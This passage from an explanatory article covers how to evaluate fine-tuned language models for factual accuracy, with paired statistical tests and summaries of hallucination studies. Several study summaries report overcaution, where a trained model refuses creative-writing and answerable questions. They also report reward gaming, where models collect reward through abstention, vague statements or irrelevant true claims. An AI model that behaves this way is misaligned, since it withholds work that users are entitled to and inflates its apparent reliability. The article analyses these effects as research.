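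A search for shared names, answers and unusual phrases can find much of the remaining overlap. If a few test questions are in the training data, the tester should remove them for every model and report scores with and without them. Overlap with pretraining data is harder to check, but it matters less when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because both versions had the same pretraining.

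### Equal effort and the choice of checkpoint

Developers often put more work into a new method than into the baseline. They may try 20 combinations of settings for the new method, then run the baseline once with a prompt from an older paper. The difference in scores is then partly due to the extra tuning. Each method should get a similar budget for trying out prompts and settings, and the report should include the number of attempts.

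Developers should make all of these choices using a development set, a separate group of questions that are not in the final test. They usually save several *checkpoints*, or copies of the model at different stages of training. If they run all of them on the final test and report the best score, that score will be too high on average.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but their test scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above their true accuracy. If the developer compares that score with a baseline tested once, the 1.5 points will look like an improvement. The developer can avoid this by choosing a checkpoint on the development set and testing only that one.

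Stopping rules can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% of its score on any of their general benchmarks. They used the same benchmarks to show that the model had kept its other skills, so the rule helps explain why those scores held up. One baseline, trained with a different reward, lost 22.8% on one of these benchmarks, so the limit does not seem to have constrained it in the same way.

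### Comparing the models question by question

Even a well-designed comparison can produce a difference by chance. Suppose an untouched and a fine-tuned model answer the same 1,000 questions. Only the fine-tuned model is right on 90 of them, and only the untouched model is right on 60. On the remaining 850, both are right or both are wrong. The fine-tuned model is therefore 3 percentage points more accurate.

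*McNemar's test* uses only the questions on which the models differ:

*z* = (won − lost) / √(won + lost) = (90 − 60) / √150 ≈ 2.4

If the models were equally accurate, a *z* score beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time, so 2.4 is fairly good evidence of a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points.

If the tester ignores the pairing and treats the results as two separate samples, with accuracy *p* near 40% and *n* questions each, the calculation becomes

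*z* = difference / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.03 / √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4

The same 3-point gain no longer looks convincing in the second calculation because it allows for one model getting easier questions by chance, which cannot happen when both models answer the same questions.

Reports should therefore give the numbers of questions won and lost as well as the two accuracies. In the veterinary test, the fine-tuned model got 12 more of the 146 questions right. The published percentages would be the same whether it won 24 and lost 12, which gives a *z* of 2.0, or won 30 and lost 18, which gives only 1.7.

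A similar test can compare rates of wrong answers, which rose by 14 points in the invented example while accuracy barely changed. For scores that are not simply right or wrong, such as the share of supported claims in each response, Becker and colleagues use a paired alternative, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

The number of questions a test needs depends on the size of the difference and how often the models disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *d* when one model is right and the other wrong on a share *q* of questions, an approximate formula is

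*n* = 7.84 × *q* / *d*²

If exactly one of the two models is correct on 15% of questions, detecting a 3-point accuracy gap takes about 1,300 questions when both models answer the same ones. With separate samples and accuracy near 40%, it takes about 4,200 questions per model. Detecting a 1-point gap takes nearly 12,000 questions even when both models answer the same ones, so a test of a few hundred questions can detect only large gaps.

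These formulas assume that the questions are independent. The river dataset has at least two questions for most rivers, and a model that answers one question about a river correctly may be more likely to answer another correctly, so the tester should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole rivers or documents, not single questions.

### Variation between training runs

A paired test compares two particular models, so it does not measure how much the results would change if the developer repeated the training with the examples in a different random order. The retrained model would answer some questions differently, and its score might be a few points higher or lower.

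Suppose two methods' scores each vary across runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between a single run of each method then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. Even if the methods were equally good, the two runs would differ by 3 points or more about 29% of the time, so a 3-point gap between single runs is weak evidence that either method is better.

The untouched model does not vary in this way because it gets no new training. When it is the baseline, only the fine-tuned model's 2 points of variation count, and a gap of at least 3 points would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

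Developers can solve this problem by adding training runs, but not by adding test questions. With five runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between their averages falls to about 1.3 points. A 3-point gap would then be just large enough to pass the usual significance test. Developers should report every run, because the best of ten runs of a method would score about 3 points above its average.

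The number of training runs needed depends on the decision. A company choosing between two finished models only needs to know which is better, so a paired test on enough relevant questions is sufficient. A researcher recommending a training method needs several runs, and preferably several base models and datasets. Lyu's confidence intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Lyu also recalculated the results leaving out one model pair or benchmark at a time, to show how much they depended on particular models and benchmarks.

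### Which claims a comparison supports

In the table, we assume that the grader is about equally accurate for both models and, except in the last row, that both models answered the same questions.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match is higher than for the untouched model | More answers match the references | The model gives more correct answers |
| More answers are correct than for the untouched model | The trained model does better on these questions with this prompt | Training added facts |
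| The trained model still does better when the untouched model sees example answers | Training did more than those examples | The gain came from new facts, not better recall |
| A model trained on the facts beats one trained only on the format, on reworded questions about those facts | The model learned facts from the training data | It is more reliable on other facts |
| Wrong answers fall when abstention is allowed, but accuracy is unchanged when the model must answer | The model is better at choosing when to answer | It knows more |
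| A paired test finds a difference between single runs | One model is better than the other on questions like these | One training method is better |
| Several runs of each method differ, with equal tuning effort and separate test data | One method is better for this base model and type of data | It is better for other models or subjects |
| The models answered different questions, chosen in an unknown way | Each model's score on its own questions | Either model is more accurate |

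## What fine-tuning studies have shown about factual reliability

Fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know can make it less reliable about facts it does know. Most later work on this problem builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions such as where a person was born or who founded a company.

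### Known and unknown facts

To find out which facts the model already knew, Gekhman and colleagues asked each question with ten different sets of four sample questions and answers. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the facts into four groups by exact match:

- *Highly known*: the most likely answer was right with all ten sets.
- *Maybe known*: it was right with some of the sets.
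- *Weakly known*: it was never right, but at least one random sample was.
- *Unknown*: none of the 170 answers was right.

Exact match can label a fact unknown when the model knows it, but when the researchers checked 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong. Later results also supported the unknown label, since the model got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, whatever it was trained on.

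They then trained a separate copy of the model on each group. Every copy received 6,142 examples with the same mix of question types, and no name in the training questions or answers appeared in the test. These are the exact-match scores at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the data:

| Training facts | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test facts, best point | Highly known test facts, 50 passes |
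|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Long training on unknown facts lowered the model's score by 12 points overall and by 40 points on facts it had always got right. The amount of training and the answer format were the same for every copy of the model, so neither explains the loss. Removing the unknown examples from mixed training sets raised the final score, so those examples did harm beyond taking the place of better ones. Stopping training early avoided most of the loss because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

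Across many mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. By this estimate, learning unknown facts harms the model about as much as practising known ones helps it.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". They used a training set that was half known and half unknown. After 50 passes through the data, the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and got 38.8% right. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. It was much better at choosing when to answer, although correct answers fell from 38.8% to about 34% of all questions, while wrong answers fell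 from 61.2% to about 21%.

### The same effect in longer answers

Most fine-tuning data consists of full responses to instructions, and one response can mix known and unknown claims. Becker and colleagues looked for the effect in such data with the three training sets described earlier, which differ in their share of known claims. Each version of Qwen3 4B then wrote biographies of 500 people, and a language model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The unsupported claims and the last column are calculated from the published figures:

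| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore | FActScore without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 69.9 | about 47 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 38.7 | about 37 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 38.4 | about 38 |

The version trained only on known claims made far fewer unsupported claims, largely because it declined 214 of the 500 requests. All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, so the claims in the other responses must have affected how often the model refused. This version of FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported, which accounts for most of the 31-point gap between the top and bottom rows. The remaining gap of about 10 points may come partly from declining the harder biographies. The 50% set did as much damage as the 0% set, whereas in the 2024 formula the damage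 grows steadily as the share of known claims falls.

Becker and colleagues' main method, Recall Rewrite, removes unknown claims from existing training data. For each claim, GPT-5-mini writes five questions, and the base model answers each of them twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that implies it and at most two get one that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini then deletes the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little remains. A simpler existing method, UNITcut, deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. On the same biographies, the results were:

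| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 34.1 |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite has a much higher FActScore than UNITcut, but it lost half of the supported claims. UNITcut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and lost almost no supported ones. Recall Rewrite is the better choice only if the harm from an unsupported claim is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a supported one.

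Recall Rewrite had little effect on other skills. The average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9. But the model became too cautious in places, refusing 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, most of which asked for creative writing. On questions about concepts that may or may not exist, it refused 66% of the unanswerable ones, up from 44% with the original data. Its calculated refusal rate on the answerable ones also rose, from 12% to about 27%.

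### Guessing or forgetting

Training on unknown facts might harm a model by teaching it to answer whether or not it knows, or by damaging the facts it has stored. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that it damages stored facts. They repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on highly known facts that were not in the training data. The smallest model got 95.8% of these right after training on known facts only, but 78.0% when unknown facts were added.

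To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely, but with a million invented places, its accuracy on real ones fell by 39 points after training on the realistic names and by at most 4 after training on the codes. If the training had simply taught the model to answer whether or not it knew the answer, the codes should have reduced accuracy as much as the names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that fits this account, in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

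Guessing could still be a cause of Becker and colleagues' results. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known, where a greater tendency to guess adds few errors unless recall has also weakened. The biographies covered many people the model knew little about, so guessing could cause many more errors.

Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the damage with *self-distillation*. They saved a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts, then added a penalty during further training if the model's answer probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell 2 points from its best score during training, instead of about 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the model's attention layers kept accuracy at 93.1%, but the model learned almost no new facts.

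The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on known facts was 79.5%, compared with 82.0% before training and 85.2% with self-distillation. The 7.4-point loss emphasized in the paper is measured from the best score any of the runs reached. The loss relative to the model before training was 2.6 points.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

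Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that training may have weakened recall without erasing the facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately in 13 models, without fine-tuning any of them, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave each model the article's text up to the answer and had it either continue the text or answer a question. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model is right more than half the time on either task.

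The model counts as *knowing* the fact only if it meets the same standard on four questions that it answers without the article. Two of them follow the order in which the article states the fact, and two reverse it. For example, a model may be able to name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not the band that played its first gig at that club.

Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer directly. Letting them write out their thinking first reduced this to 11–12%. Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a model has to pass only one of two tasks to show storage but all four questions to show recall. But recall also varied much more than storage with how widely read the source page was. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read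 pages and 99.5% from popular ones, and it directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of those encoded facts. The grades seem sound, since graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of answers.

A fine-tuned model can score higher without having learned any new facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' results, a copy of the model trained on maybe-known facts scored 69.9% on other maybe-known facts, while a copy trained on highly known facts scored 60.1%. Neither training set contained any of the tested facts, so the extra correct answers must have come from better use of what the model had already stored.

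A tester can run Calderon and colleagues' storage and recall tests before and after training to distinguish improved recall from newly added facts. If a fact was already encoded but the model answers questions about it correctly only after training, its recall has improved. If the fact was not encoded before but the model can correctly answer several differently worded questions about it afterwards, training probably added it.

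Model size affects whether missing facts or failed recall is the bigger problem. Gemma 3 had failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Many of a small model's errors therefore come from missing facts, which better recall cannot fix.

### Rewarding responses without errors

Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. In the binary method of Chen and colleagues, a response earns 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. They compared this reward with four alternatives on Qwen3 8B: supervised training on the model's most factual responses, preference training on pairs of more and less factual ones, a reward for general quality, and a reward based on VeriScore, the share of claims with support. The first three result columns are hallucination rates and the last two are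 scores on other tests, all in percent:

| Training | False claims in biographies | Wrong answers, PopQA | Wrong answers, GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval (general chat) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised | 75.3 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Preference pairs | 66.9 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| General quality reward | 80.4 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
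| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 45.8 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The comparison between the two factual rewards is the most informative because both use reinforcement learning on the same model. The binary reward did better on every hallucination test and avoided the large drop in general chat performance seen with the VeriScore reward. With the VeriScore reward, the model learned to make broad, safe statements or to add true but irrelevant ones. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score did not prevent this, so the binary reward's advantage must also have come from judging the response as a whole.

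The model mainly became better at choosing which claims and answers to withhold. As reported earlier, its accuracy barely changed when it had to answer, and the claims it dropped from biographies were mostly false. When it could abstain, it abstained on 55.2% of the PopQA questions. Calculated as a share of all questions, correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%, while wrong answers fell by 44 points. On GPQA, correct answers fell by about 5 points and wrong answers by 22.

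Even so, 60% of the answers the trained model gave on PopQA were wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scored about −9, below the 0 it would get by declining every question.

A model can exploit the binary reward by abstaining, which earns as much as a correct answer, or by giving a vague response that is hard to contradict. To keep the model informative, Chen and colleagues penalize it for drifting too far from the original model. When they weakened that penalty in one experiment, the model produced short answers with little content. Anyone who uses this method should therefore track the number of correct claims as well as the hallucination rate.

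### Rewarding honest confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to state how likely it is to be right. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained it only on mathematics problems. If the model states a confidence *p*, and *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = 2*pv* − *p*²

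If a model states confidence *p* and its true chance of being right is *q*, its average reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which equals *q*² − (*p* − *q*)². For any given *q*, the reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right. The reward also rises with *q*, so it still encourages correct answers.

Wu and colleagues first tried something closer to an open rubric, with a confidence threshold and the matching penalty stated in each training prompt. In this preliminary experiment, the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was, and it declined too many questions even when guessing carried no penalty. One short experiment on a small model does not settle whether the approach can work.

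The honest-confidence reward worked well in mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.79 to 0.90. Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA, although the training contained no factual questions:

| Model | Accuracy on SimpleQA | AUROC of confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
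|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 | 0.762 |
| After training | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.341 |

Fine-tuning did not improve the model's accuracy, which fell by 0.4 points, a drop small enough to be chance. Its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, but they were still far too high. A model that assigned 6% confidence to every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.055. If answers with less than 50% confidence were withheld, the fine-tuned model would still have given wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions, compared with about 80% before fine-tuning.

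Wu and colleagues describe the mathematics-trained model's calibration error as comparable to that of leading models. It was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, but clearly worse than Grok 4's 0.307 and GPT-5's 0.098. A version that took its confidence from the critic, another part of the training system, answered only 3.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Training on mathematics may therefore reduce factual accuracy somewhat, depending on the method.

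### When thinking changes a right answer

Thinking before answering usually helps recall, but it can also lead a model away from a correct answer. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 8B with and without thinking on TriviaQA. Thinking corrected 11.7% of the answers but turned another 7.5% from right to wrong. It corrected more answers than it spoiled at all five model sizes they tested.

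The MARGO method samples eight answers to each training question, six with thinking and two without, and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If the model is right 40% of the time with thinking and 90% without, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average for the mixed group is 0.525. A wrong answer after thinking is then 0.525 below average, compared with 0.4 if the group contained only thinking answers. Training therefore discourages thinking more strongly on questions where the direct answer is usually right.

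These are average accuracies over six sets of factual questions:

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with thinking | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, same questions | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| MARGO | 25.5% | 29.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training questions is a good control, and the comparison shows that the questions alone were not enough. The choice of questions also mattered, since Qwen3 4B gained almost nothing from MARGO with a random set of TriviaQA questions.

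New knowledge is unlikely to explain these results, because Wang and colleagues trained each model on about 5,700 questions that it could already answer well in one of the two modes. Saying less is also an unlikely explanation, since the 4B model's responses became 3–5% shorter and the 8B model's became up to 1.5% longer. Average scores on mathematics tests rose slightly.

Some of MARGO's accuracy gain may come from more guessing. Both the reward and the test treat an abstention as a wrong answer, so the model may have replaced some abstentions with guesses, some correct and others wrong. As described earlier, GPT-5-mini gained almost 6 points of accuracy on SimpleQA just from an instruction to guess. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded guessing in the same way but produced a much smaller gain, which counts against this explanation. But the published accuracies cannot show whether MARGO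 reduced the number of false answers, as the paper's title claims. Wang and colleagues could settle this by publishing the grader's "incorrect" and "not attempted" counts separately.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Starting models | Comparison | Main result | Most likely change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | Training on maybe-known or unknown facts | 43.2% or 25.8% exact match after 50 passes | Loss or weaker recall of old facts |
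| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Training without or with unknown facts | 95.8% or 78.0% of known facts right (1.5B) | Loss or weaker recall of old facts |
| Becker and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B | All or none of the training claims known | 51.8% or 39.1% of claims supported (Qwen3) | More refusals |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 8B | Binary reward or other training | PopQA errors down from 71.2% to 26.8% (8B) | More abstention and fewer doubtful claims |
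| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Before or after confidence training | AUROC on SimpleQA up from 0.56 to 0.70 | More useful confidence |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3 4B and 8B | MARGO or ordinary reinforcement learning | About 2 points more accuracy | Better recall, perhaps more guessing |

Unlike the Licensing Oracle comparison, the main comparison in each of these studies uses the same test questions for every version of the model. The best-supported finding is that long training on unknown facts is harmful, because this appeared in several model families and with both short answers and biographies. The studies also agree that a model can make fewer errors without knowing more. Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this, because they tested the same model with and without the option to abstain.

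The effect sizes are not comparable across studies. Becker and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used the FActScore biographies to test a Qwen3 4B model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned. Becker and colleagues found that 39.5% of the model's claims were unsupported, while Chen and colleagues found that 81.9% were. They used different releases of the model and different ways of extracting and checking claims, and Becker and colleagues' figure excludes the 243 people the model declined to write about. The 42-point gap between their results is larger than most of the gains in the table.

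Except for PaLM 2-S, the models trained in these studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Such models lack many facts, so teaching them to abstain can remove a large share of their errors. If leading models have stored most of the facts in a test and err mainly because they fail to recall them, the same training might make them abstain from questions they could have answered with better recall. Calderon and colleagues tested leading models but did not train them, so these studies don't show which effect would be larger.

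The MARGO result also depends most on a single grader. Qwen3-32B selected the training questions, assigned the rewards and graded the tests, so the trained model may have learned to give answers that Qwen3-32B accepts but people would not. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-32B for the rewards but OpenAI models for most of the grading, which reduces this risk. MARGO's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning was about 2 points, small enough that differences between training runs could matter, although it appeared at both model sizes and on all six question sets.
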